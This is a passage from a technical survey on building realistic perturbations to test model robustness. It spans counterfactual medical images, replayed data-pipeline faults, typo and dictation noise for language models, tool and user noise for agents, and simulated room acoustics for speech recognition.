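The counterfactual images underestimated the effect of the 2000D, the older scanner, and were hardly more accurate for it than a gamma change. Simple perturbations did better on the Lorad, probably because they predicted almost no change for any mammography scanner and performance on the Lorad changed little.

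The comparison also favors the generator because it was trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses and without the patients in the final test. The simple perturbations had fixed settings that were not based on those images. Fitting brightness, contrast and blur to the same images would make the comparison fairer. Because the generator needs images from the target scanner, this method cannot test how a system would perform on a scanner from which nobody has images.

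The causal graph is another assumption. If one scanner stands in an emergency department, its images will show sicker patients, and a generator may learn signs of illness as part of how that scanner's images look. Similarly, Stammel and colleagues caution that changing the recorded sex may alter features that are only correlated with sex in the data.

### What a generator can hide or invent

A generator can lose the feature that determines the label. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks for unwanted changes. If no change is requested, the generator should return the original image. If it makes a change and then reverses it, it should recover the original. Separate classifiers should detect that the requested attribute has changed and the others have not.

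In one test, the generators were meant to change only the direction from which the X-ray was taken. After a hierarchical variational autoencoder changed the images, a classifier recognized the patient's original sex in 73% of them, compared with 93% to 95% for three other generators. For fluid around the lungs, the corresponding figure was 71% to 76% for all four. Some of these apparent changes may be classifier errors. But if a generator adds or removes fluid, the original label is wrong for testing a model that detects fluid. Stammel and colleagues also used a hierarchical variational autoencoder, but with different data and different changes, so these figures don't apply directly to their generator.

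Generators can also lose fine detail. Many, including the one Xing and colleagues propose, first compress the image, and later steps cannot recover what the compression discards. A tester can measure the effect by running the classifier on images that the generator has rebuilt without any requested change, since any drop in performance there comes from the generator rather than the shift.

Generators also learn which things occur together. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the two usually appear together in X-rays. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung, but an existing editor guided only by text could remove the drain along with the disease. Their own editor, *RadEdit*, uses one mask for the region to change and another for the region to keep.

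With the drains in place, a classifier that had been 93% accurate on ordinary test data was only 18% accurate on the edited images, apparently because it had learned to detect drains. To check whether flaws in the editing caused the drop, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, trained on other data to outline both the collapsed lung and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 94% to 82%. In a similar test with COVID-19, a classifier that could use differences between hospitals fell from 99.1% to 5.5%, while one without that shortcut scored 74.4% on real images and 76.0% on edited ones. These results are good evidence against editing flaws that would mislead every classifier, but a flaw might still affect only the weaker one.

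A poor image editor can make a sound model look bad. Pérez-García and colleagues edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, then had a model outline the lungs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the model's outlines and the true ones was 95.5 on the original images, 93.9 after editing with masks, and 80.1 after editing with text alone. The text-guided editor had moved the edges of the lungs. A tester who used only that editor would have blamed the model for a 15-point drop that came mostly from the editing.

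Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, often have a guidance setting that strengthens the requested attribute when editing an image. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that increasing guidance can also amplify attributes that should stay the same. This makes guidance a risky way to control the severity of a perturbation.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) instead control severity by multiplying a small learned adjustment to the diffusion model's weights by a scale $s$. They train a separate adjustment for each object class and each shift, such as snow or a painting style, and switch it off during the early steps of generation, which fix the picture's layout. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 shifts and found that some rankings depended on severity. One vision transformer did better than the other networks when the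 painting style was mild but worse when it was strong.

Strong settings sometimes made the object unrecognizable, so the researchers built an automatic filter. It removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class, and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A common filter based on matching images to text removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. That filter discarded so many hard but valid images that it made classifiers look more robust than they were. In the filtered benchmark, people judged that about 1% of images did not show the stated class.

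Generated images may be easier to classify than real ones, even when they are valid. Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on a dataset of real photographs and tested it on generated fog, rain and snow. Its accuracy stayed around 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and then began to fall, but remained higher than on real photographs of the same weather. They attribute this to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as poor image quality. This is plausible, but the generated weather may also have been too mild or too tidy, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

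Other recent tests add different safeguards. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses a language model to suggest changes to a description of an image, generates the altered image, and has people check the results. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses current image editors to alter photographs, for example by replacing seagulls with pigeons, and measures whether the pixels changed mainly inside the intended region. This check would catch a moved lung border, but it does not suit a change of scanner, which should affect the whole image.

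*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) compared real images with ones from four recent generators. A classifier could tell them apart, though not perfectly. Among models trained only on synthetic images, those with higher error on synthetic test images generally had higher error on real ones too. But a model can do well on synthetic images and badly on real ones, and a tester can't detect this without real images.

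### When to collect real data instead

Collecting labeled data is often the better choice when the tester already has images from the new setting and the labels are cheap. Every mammogram has a density category, for example. If a model is 80% accurate on a new scanner, the tester could estimate that accuracy from 400 labeled mammograms with a standard error of 2 percentage points, without a causal graph or a generator.

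A generator is more useful when the condition is rare. In one of Stammel and colleagues' matched X-ray groups, 121 of 6,179 images showed pneumonia. At that rate, finding 100 cases would require labeling about 5,000 images. Generators can also change one cause at a time, whereas a new hospital usually differs in its scanners, patients and procedures at once.

A few real images can sometimes confirm a result obtained with generated ones. Pérez-García and colleagues had 628 edited images with a drain and no collapsed lung, but only 16 real ones in their test set. Sixteen images are too few to estimate accuracy well, but they are enough to tell 93% from 18%, since a classifier would get about 15 right at 93% accuracy and about 3 right at 18%.

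### Replaying observed changes in tabular records

With tabular records, a tester can often repeat the fault that altered the data instead of training a generator to imitate it. Leest and colleagues, whose streaming example showed how a failed join can look like a change in behavior, separate the true values $X$ from the recorded values $X^*$. A change in the population affects $P(X,Y)$, while a fault in the data pipeline affects $P(X^*\mid X)$. Their method replays both on older records with known labels:

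1. Logs from the pipeline show what has gone wrong, such as the share of joins that now fail. The tester applies the same fault to the older records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the pipeline would.
2. The tester reweights the older records to match the current population. The weights are $P_{\text{now}}(a)/P_{\text{old}}(a)$, where $a$ contains only variables that the faults have not affected.
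3. The model makes predictions for the altered records, and the tester scores them against the known labels using the weights.

The method covers missing fields, failed joins, outdated tables, delayed events, changes in how source data is converted into inputs, and software updates that change several inputs together.

An invented example shows why both changes matter. Suppose a model is right for 80% of new subscribers and 90% of long-standing ones, and the older records contain equal numbers of each. New subscribers now make up 80%, and a join fails for a random half of the records, where accuracy falls to 60% for new subscribers and 88% for long-standing ones. Reweighting the older records to match the new mix, without replaying the fault, gives an estimated accuracy of 82%. Replaying the fault without reweighting gives 79.5%. Doing both gives the correct figure, 73.8%. Repairing the join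 would raise accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, but a test on the old mix would show a gain of only 5.5.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on real datasets in which the population differed between the older and current records. They added the faults themselves. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for the missing-data fault.

| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Replay fault only | Both |
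|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.38 | 2.54 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Streaming subscribers | 13.45 | 4.50 | 12.32 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 3.00 | 5.60 | 1.46 |

Doing both was usually best for other faults and measures too, with a few exceptions. For example, when predicting the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave an average error of 0.0290, while doing both gave 0.0339.

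In the main experiments, the tester had identified every fault correctly, which may not be possible with real logs. When four faults occurred at once and the tester knew of only some, the estimates were less accurate, but they improved with each fault identified.

The researchers also followed the streaming model over 12 weeks with five added faults. In week 6, a failed join affected many records, but fixing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting a currency-unit mix-up offered by far the largest gain. The full method identified this, whereas replaying the fault without reweighting suggested that the repair would be slightly harmful. An alert that counts affected records would not have shown which repair mattered.

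In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply, even without the added faults, and the method missed the fall. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Reweighting assumes that people with the same values of $a$ have the same mix of other characteristics and outcomes as before, so it cannot reproduce a change in how those people behave.

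## How is realistic noise built for language models and agents?

Realistic noise for a language model imitates the mistakes people make when they type or speak. Testers build it from collections of real mistakes, from rules about how people type, or by having another language model rewrite the input. An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software, must also handle faults in that software.

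### From scrambled letters to real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested systems that translate talks from French, German and Czech into English. They collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and texts by language learners, then replaced each word in the test talks with a mistake collected for it, if there was one. This changed 40% to 51% of the words. For synthetic noise, they shuffled the letters of a word, swapped two of them, or replaced one with a character from an adjacent key.

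BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a human one. One French system's BLEU score was 42.5 on clean text, 17.4 with natural errors and 8.3 with keyboard errors. The keyboard errors affected every word and the natural errors fewer than half, so the lower score doesn't show that keyboard errors are more harmful.

Belinkov and Bisk trained a simpler French system on different kinds of noise to test whether robustness to one kind of error carries over to another. The system represents each word by an average over its letters, so shuffling the letters has no effect.

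| Training text | Clean or shuffled test text | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 31.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Natural errors | 26.9 | 5.3 | 27.5 |

Training on keyboard errors raised the score on such errors by 25 points but hardly helped with real mistakes. Training on real mistakes helped with those but lowered the score on clean text by 7 points.

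Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result with a different mixture. They left 60% of the training words unchanged, and each remaining word had an equal chance of having a letter deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped. On a German test with real misspellings in 39% of the words, this training raised the score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the misspellings. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech.

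Deletions contributed most, and without them the German score was only 15.0. Belinkov and Bisk had used neither deletions nor insertions, which may be why their synthetic training didn't carry over, though the two groups also used different networks.

The same training made almost no difference on Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts differ from standard text mainly in vocabulary and style, such as "catho" for "catholique", rather than in spelling. A test built from random letter errors would therefore be a poor measure of how well a system handles slang.

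### Typing errors that follow the keyboard

*MulTypo*, a program by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitates typing in 12 languages. The tester sets the number of typos per 100 words. For each typo, the program makes three random choices:

1. It picks a word $w$ with probability $\sqrt{|w|}/\sum_v\sqrt{|v|}$, where $|w|$ is the word's length and the sum covers all words in the text. A 16-letter word is twice as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. Each typo halves the word's weight for the next draw.
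2. It picks a position. The first letter never changes, and the weight rises evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In a five-letter word, a third of the typos fall on the last letter.
3. It picks an error. Replacements, deletions and swaps each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertions 15.25%. A replacement comes from the next key to the left or right, and a swap must involve letters that a touch typist types with different hands.

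The program skips numbers and number words, since a typo there could change the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested MulTypo's realism by asking at least 15 people per language whether the typos in a sentence looked natural. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 sentences whose errors were generated without regard to keyboard layout. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic. However, the raters saw no sentences with real typos, so we don't know how many of those they would have called natural.

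A second check compared how the generated noise and real errors from Wikipedia edits affected the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Typos per 100 words | Random typos | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 10 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
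| Reading comprehension | 40 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 70 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

MulTypo was the mildest of the three methods in 12 of 15 comparisons, which covered five tasks at three rates each, although Zhao and colleagues describe its effect as generally between those of the other two. Scores under MulTypo may therefore be too optimistic, particularly at high rates. Some of the gap may have other causes. The Wikipedia edits include word replacements that change the meaning, and MulTypo is easier on mathematics because it skips numbers.

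Results in English can also be a poor guide to results in other languages. With 10 typos per 100 words, Qwen models lost 5.6% of their clean score in English and 17.5% in Bengali, averaged over tasks.

MulTypo models physical keyboards without autocorrect. Software that corrects text before it reaches the model could make the noise milder or add new errors. When Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelled text through a spell checker before Google Translate, the score rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French but fell from 12.3 to 11.2 for Czech.

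### Typing compared with dictation

Many people now dictate their requests, and some dictation tools use a language model to tidy the transcript. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) built HIVE, a test suite with 11 perturbations for speech and six for typing. They used it to test five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions.

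Simple rules produce the typing errors. To imitate speech, another language model rewrites the written question as a person might say it, and in some versions the result is then shortened or tidied. Rules also add or remove single features of speech, such as "um" and other fillers. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy in percent. The average in the last column includes only questions that a language model judged to have kept their meaning.

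| Change to the question | Loss on all questions | Loss where meaning was kept |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request compressed into a concise question | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| Conversational transcript | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Conversational transcript, fillers removed | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Transcript in the style of a prepared talk | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Written question with fillers added | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Letters replaced at random | 5.9 | 5.3 |
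| Letters replaced by a neighboring key | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Spaces left out | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Compression did by far the most damage, but about 27% of the compressed questions failed the check that their meaning was preserved. The check is imperfect, partly because the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, both rewrote and judged the questions. Hu and colleagues examined 20 arithmetic questions that had passed the check and that one model answered correctly in written form but incorrectly as conversational transcripts. In three of them, the rewrite had changed the meaning.

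In most of the other failures, the model misunderstood the question rather than making an arithmetic error. In one question, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the model has to work out how many plays remain in total on two DVDs that have been played 356 and 135 times. It correctly answered 1,509 when given the written version. When given the run-on spoken version, it applied the 1,000-play limit to both DVDs together and answered 509.

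Keyboard layout mattered less than the type of error. Neighboring-key errors lowered accuracy by 3.07 percentage points, compared with 3.61 for random letters. The difference was statistically significant over 25 combinations of model and random seed, but these came from only five models. When different errors changed the same share of characters (15.7%), replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. Getting the proportions of error types wrong could therefore be a bigger mistake than ignoring keyboard layout. HIVE itself has no perturbation that deletes a letter, although deletions make up more than a quarter of MulTypo's errors.

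In these tests, accuracy stayed about level until roughly 12% of words contained an error. When every word contained one, accuracy on one arithmetic benchmark fell by 30 to 40 points. Errors also did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words were about twice as damaging as one edit in each of 50%. A single typo rate therefore doesn't fully describe how severe the noise is.

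Hu and colleagues explain much of this by the share of original tokens that survive a perturbation. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a language model splits its input. Across 18 perturbations, those that preserved more of the original tokens tended to harm accuracy less, with a correlation of 0.79 between the share preserved and the change in accuracy. Compression preserved only 52%. The number of added tokens was much more weakly related to the harm.

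Token loss helps predict how far scores fall, but it cannot be the only cause. Adding fillers kept 95% of the tokens and still lowered scores by 2.6 points. In a small test on 164 questions, letting one model reason before answering removed the measurable drop from random letters, even though a wrong letter breaks up tokens. In the same test, the drop from compression grew from 27.0 to 33.5 points. Several of the 18 perturbations are variants of the same transcript, so the correlation rests on less evidence than 18 independent perturbations would provide.

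The speech results come from imitated transcripts, with no recorded speakers or actual speech-recognition errors. Hu and colleagues chose not to use a synthetic voice because speech software transcribes it almost perfectly. They also warn against assuming that losses would be the same size in the stronger models behind commercial voice assistants.

### Testing the unaltered input twice

In HIVE, Hu and colleagues ran the unaltered questions twice as a control, and 7.5% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The models always chose the most probable next token, so in principle both runs should have matched, but small differences in how the computer grouped and added numbers changed some answers.

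Without this control, a tester could attribute those changes to the perturbation. In a test with 200 questions, 7.5% is 15 answers. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference in accuracy between two identical runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15}/200$, or 1.9 percentage points. A drop of 3 points, about what neighboring-key errors cause, could therefore occur with no perturbation. Hu and colleagues could measure a drop this small because they averaged over about 29,000 pairs of answers, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.16 points.

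The control matters even more when the measure is how often answers change. A perturbation that changed 8% of answers would look harmful on its own, but not if rerunning the model on the unchanged inputs changed 7.5%.

Other controls test the explanation for a drop in accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that adding fillers to written questions lowered accuracy, but removing fillers from conversational transcripts did not improve it. The first experiment alone might have led them to recommend filtering out "um" and "like". Together, the experiments suggest that fillers can lower accuracy, but that the transcripts' run-on structure lowers it enough on its own that removing fillers doesn't help.

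They also checked whether scores fell because the models had memorized well-known questions and failed to recognize them in a new form. Across the six kinds of spoken transcript, scores fell by an average of 9.0 percentage points on a popular arithmetic benchmark and 7.1 points on newly written questions in the same style, so memorization could explain only part of the drop.

### Errors in combination

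Real messages often contain several kinds of error at once. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, combined MulTypo with a program that rewrites questions as a beginner in English might phrase them. The rewriting imitates speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, Mandarin and Spanish. They measured the interaction as

$$\delta=(\Delta_{\text{ESL}}+\Delta_{\text{typo}})-\Delta_{\text{both}},$$

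where each $\Delta$ is the drop from the clean score and ESL stands for English as a second language. If $\delta$ is zero, the separate drops add up to the combined one. A positive value means that the combination does less damage than the sum, and a negative value that it does more.

The next table shows the drops on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 70 typos per 100 words. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the eight language backgrounds.

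| Model | Second-language English | Typos | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 26.9 |

For the first three models, the sum is close to the combined drop. (The paper's text gives GPT-5.2 an average interaction of 10.8 points on this exam, but the scores published in the paper imply a value near zero.) For Llama, the sum exceeds the combined drop by nearly 13 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to saturation, since a model that already fails many questions has fewer correct answers left to lose.

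An error in Llama's clean score could also produce this result. Written in terms of the scores $P$, the interaction is

$$\delta=P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{ESL}}-P_{\text{typo}}+P_{\text{both}},$$

so any error in the clean score goes straight into $\delta$. Just 10 typos per 100 words lowered Llama's score by 10.5 points, from 69.2% to 58.7%. The same typo rate cost the other models at most 2 points, and it cost Llama only about 1 point on second-language text. If Llama's true clean score were 60%, its interaction would be 3.6 points instead of 12.8. Liu and colleagues used a setting that makes answers vary at random, and they report no second run of the clean questions, which would have helped to settle this.

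In conversation, the sum of the separate drops predicted the combined drop less reliably. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades replies, clean scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.4. On average, the combined drop was 0.21 larger than the sum for GPT-5.2 and 0.15 larger for DeepSeek, but 0.12 smaller for Qwen. A tester therefore has to run the combination to learn its effect, even for models that do well on each separate test.

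The beginner-style, second-language rewriting may also remove information. GPT-5.2 lost three times as much accuracy from it as from severe typos, and some of that loss could occur because the simplification removed technical wording from exam questions.

### Noise in an agent's instructions and tools

An agent may receive a clear request and still fail because a tool, such as a booking system or search engine, returns an error. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, add both kinds of noise to existing agent tests. They studied records of people using agents and selected problems that were common and costly:

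| Noise from users | Noise from tools |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Failed calls |
| Contradictory instructions | Incomplete responses |
| Irrelevant details | Wrong information |
| Changes of topic | Misleading content |
| Questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge | Excessive output |

A language model then writes the noisy messages. Its own weights stay fixed, but an optimization procedure repeatedly revises its instructions, $\theta$, to find

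$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{deg}}\bigl(A_{\text{ref}},G(x;\theta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb I_{\text{solvable}}\bigl(G(x;\theta)\bigr)=1.$$

Here $x$ is the original user message or tool response, $G$ is the noise generator, and $\mathcal L_{\text{deg}}$ is the loss of performance in a reference agent, $A_{\text{ref}}$. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the reference agent. After the optimization, they used the same instructions to generate noise for every agent.

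The solvability constraint serves the same purpose as a label-preservation check. For instance, a customer may ramble about a holiday while changing a flight, but must still provide the information needed to change it. Solvability is harder to guarantee when the noise is in the tools. If the only available price list gives a wrong price, the agent has no way of knowing. After a failed call, the task remains solvable only if the agent can try again or get the information elsewhere.

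Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and average performance fell by 20.8%. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four models that could reason before acting on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Model | No added noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87 | 56 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 61 | 72 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73 | 57 | 65 |
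| o3 | 70 | 57 | 68 |

Tool noise did more damage than user noise and changed the order of the top two models. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent can often guess what a confused customer means but not what is in a database it failed to reach. Failed calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise. Most models were also more sensitive to noise in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end.

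They also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. But in their τ²-bench results, five of the seven models run both with and without reasoning lost a smaller share of their success rate to tool noise when they reasoned.

Results for individual noise types are much less certain. The user-noise scores for airline tasks are all multiples of 1/48, consistent with 12 tasks attempted four times each. A model with a true success rate of 75% would then have a standard error of at least 6 percentage points. On the same tasks, all 16 listed models scored exactly the same with and without questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge, which is very unlikely if the noisy and clean scores came from separate runs.

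Adding irrelevant details to delivery tasks raised the success rate of most models, with o3 rising from 39% to 56%. The added text may sometimes have helped, or the models may have done unusually badly on the clean runs. Repeating the clean tasks would show how much success rates vary without added noise.

### Does optimized noise stay realistic?

AgentNoiseBench takes its noise categories from real use, but it searches for messages that degrade agent performance. The search objective has no term for how likely a customer or tool is to produce a given message. A contradiction that reliably confuses o3 may therefore satisfy the solvability constraint even if hardly any customer would write it. Adaptive stress testing addresses this problem by giving improbable disturbances a lower reward, and the noise generator could use a similar penalty.

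Wang and colleagues optimize the noise to be difficult for capable agents, and keep it fixed so that the comparison is fair. The scores show no sign that o3 was at a disadvantage, although the noise was optimized against it and it is also one of the models under test. On τ²-bench, o3 lost a smaller share of its success rate than any other model under both tool noise and user noise. This result also leaves unclear how much difficulty the optimization added. Running the generator with its original instructions would show how much damage ordinary examples of the same noise do.

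Realism needs a separate check. Raters could judge generated messages much as they judged MulTypo's errors, but with logged messages mixed in, and try to tell the two apart. For tool faults, engineers could compare the generated error messages and missing fields with those in their own logs.

Even with realistic messages, the score under noise would estimate success in use only if noise were as common in use as in the test. If one task in ten had such tool noise and the rest had none, GPT-5.2 would succeed in 79% of tasks, not 61%. An operator could estimate the success rate for a particular service by replaying its logged tool failures at the rate they occur, as in the test of failed joins for the music streaming model.

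## Which findings carry over from one field to another?

Much of the evidence on perturbation models comes from images, so testers in other fields often borrow from image research. They can borrow a noise model, such as independent Gaussian noise, or a ranking of machine learning systems, by assuming that the systems most robust to one perturbation are also most robust to another. They can also borrow a general conclusion, such as the finding that robustness to one type of noise often doesn't extend to another. General conclusions have carried over better than noise models or rankings, though not always.

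### Speech in rooms and in noise

Speech recognition systems turn recordings into text. The usual measure of their mistakes is the word error rate, the number of words a system replaces, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough words that nobody spoke.

The formula for Gaussian noise works on sound without any change. Testers usually set the severity by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

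$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power of the speech}}{\text{power of the noise}}.$$

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise with a tenth of the speech's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels) had little effect on overall word error rates, but that strong reverberation raised them for some models.

Reverberation needs a different formula. In a room, each sound reaches the microphone directly and then again after bouncing off walls and furniture. The room's impulse response $h$ describes the delay and strength of these reflections. If $s$ is the speech and $n$ is background noise, the microphone records

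$$y(t)=\sum_{\tau}h(\tau)\,s(t-\tau)+n(t).$$

Engineers measure how long echoes last by the reverberation time, which is the time a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, or to a millionth of its power. With a reverberation time of 0.9 seconds, the echo of a vowel still has about 5% of its original power after 0.2 seconds, which may be enough to cover a soft consonant. With a reverberation time of 0.3 seconds, only 0.01% remains by then. Echoes are delayed copies of the speech, so independent noise does not reproduce them.

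*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested speech recognition in 114 scenarios, including noise, room acoustics, sound effects and worst-case perturbations. The table shows five of the nine English systems in its main comparison. The white noise (called Gaussian noise in the paper) and room acoustics columns give the increase in word error rate over clean speech, weighted to count more when the perturbation harms sound quality less. The last column gives the unweighted increase, in percentage points, under perturbations optimized for each recording.

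| System | Error on clean speech (%) | White noise | Room acoustics | Worst-case perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 69.1 |
| Canary | 6.0 | 2.7 | 15.3 | 61.7 |
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 53.6 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 31.1 |

Of the 36 pairs of systems, 29 rank in the same order under white noise and room acoustics, a Kendall correlation of 0.61. But among the five systems that did best under white noise, only 4 of the 10 pairs are in the same order. A tester who used only white noise could identify the weak systems but would have little basis for choosing among the strong ones.

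Canary led a public leaderboard based on natural recordings but came fifth in Shah and colleagues' average over ordinary perturbations, while Whisper large was tenth on the leaderboard and first in their average. The rankings differ partly because the leaderboard ranks systems by how many errors they make, while Shah and colleagues rank them by how much their errors increase under perturbation.

Robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case perturbations usually go together in images, but they did not in the nine speech systems, where the Kendall correlation between the white-noise and worst-case columns is −0.44. The large wav2vec system had the biggest increase in errors under white noise and the smallest in the worst case. However, the search for worst cases relies on gradients and may work less well on some types of network, which would produce the same pattern.

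The effect of training data also seems to differ between image and speech models. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped image classifiers with several natural shifts. Shah and colleagues found that larger speech models tended to be more robust, but that the hours of training speech made only a minor difference. They suspect that Whisper benefited from varied recordings, such as film soundtracks, so variety may help in both fields even if quantity matters less for speech.

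### Is a simulated recording like a real one?

Simulated room acoustics can come close to measured ones. For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber. They combined the recordings with 44 impulse responses measured in an office, and then with simulated versions of those responses. The office had bare brick walls in one configuration, furniture in another and sound-absorbing panels in a third.

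Across 15 leading systems, the average word error rate was 29.0% with measured acoustics and 27.7% with simulated ones. The average absolute difference was 1.7 points, although it reached 12.7 points for less robust systems. Saini and colleagues' 95% interval for the average gap runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the simulation was slightly too easy for these systems, although they describe the gap as roughly balanced around zero. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, and they had measurements from only one office.

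Both versions start from the same recordings, so nobody spoke in the office. The comparison therefore tests the simulation of the room but not of the speaker. People raise their voices and articulate differently when they hear noise, which is called the Lombard effect. *ProLombard* (2026) describes it as involuntary and notes that it varies with the noise, the speaker and the speech sounds. Adding noise to clean speech does not reproduce this effect. One of the datasets in *AVSRBench* (2026) isolates it by playing noise at 80 decibels through headphones worn by the speakers, which changes their speech but keeps the recording clean.

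Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, compared simulated recordings with speech recorded in real noisy places. Twelve people read newspaper sentences to a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets. To simulate each test recording, the researchers took the same sentence read in a soundproof booth and added the noise they had estimated from the real recording, at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

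For one group of speakers, a standard system had a word error rate of 18.7% on both real and simulated noisy recordings. For another group, the rate was 33.2% on the real recordings and 21.6% on the simulated ones. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the second group speaking less intelligibly in noisy places than in the booth. The Lombard effect normally does the opposite, making speech easier to understand in noise, so a tester cannot tell from the noise level alone whether added noise makes the test too hard or too easy.

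The simulated recordings were much better at predicting how far a technique would reduce errors. For the second group of speakers, using a neural network to combine the signals from the tablet's microphones cut the error rate by 56% on real recordings (from 33.2% to 14.7%) and by 55% on simulated ones (from 21.6% to 9.8%). Five types of neural network for recognizing speech sounds also ranked in the same order on both.

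The main exception was an older way of combining microphones. The next table gives word error rates in percent for the first group of speakers.

| How the system combines microphones | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one microphone only | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Minimum variance (MVDR) | 18.2 | 10.8 |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.7 | 12.5 |

Of the five methods tested for combining microphone signals, MVDR was the best on simulated recordings and the worst on real ones. It suppresses as much noise as possible while letting through sound from the speaker's direction. The simulation included only the direct path from the mouth to each microphone, so the speech always came from a single direction. In real recordings, reflections change the apparent direction at each frequency, and MVDR then cancels some of the speech. Techniques for removing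 echoes helped on real recordings but helped less, or even did harm, on simulated recordings that had no echoes to remove.

The tests of image denoisers on artificial Gaussian noise had a similar flaw. Testers should check which simplifications in the simulation match the assumptions of the method under test, because a small simplification that makes little difference to most methods can determine the result for one.

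Adding more realistic effects doesn't always help, at least in training. *RealClass* (2025) reports that simulated room acoustics lowered a classroom speech system's error rate by about 2 percentage points and simulated classroom chatter lowered it by about 3, but combining the two made performance slightly worse. The paper suggests that the echoes and the chatter may not have matched. In text, too, the effects of separate errors don't reliably predict their combined effect.

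### One language or speaker group to another

Results can fail to carry over even within speech recognition. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One perturbation inserts short stretches of steady noise between stretches of speech. The next table shows how many percentage points this added to the average error rate (measured in characters instead of words for the three Asian languages).

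| Language | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | 67.7 |
| Chinese | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Japanese | 5.0 | 118.9 |
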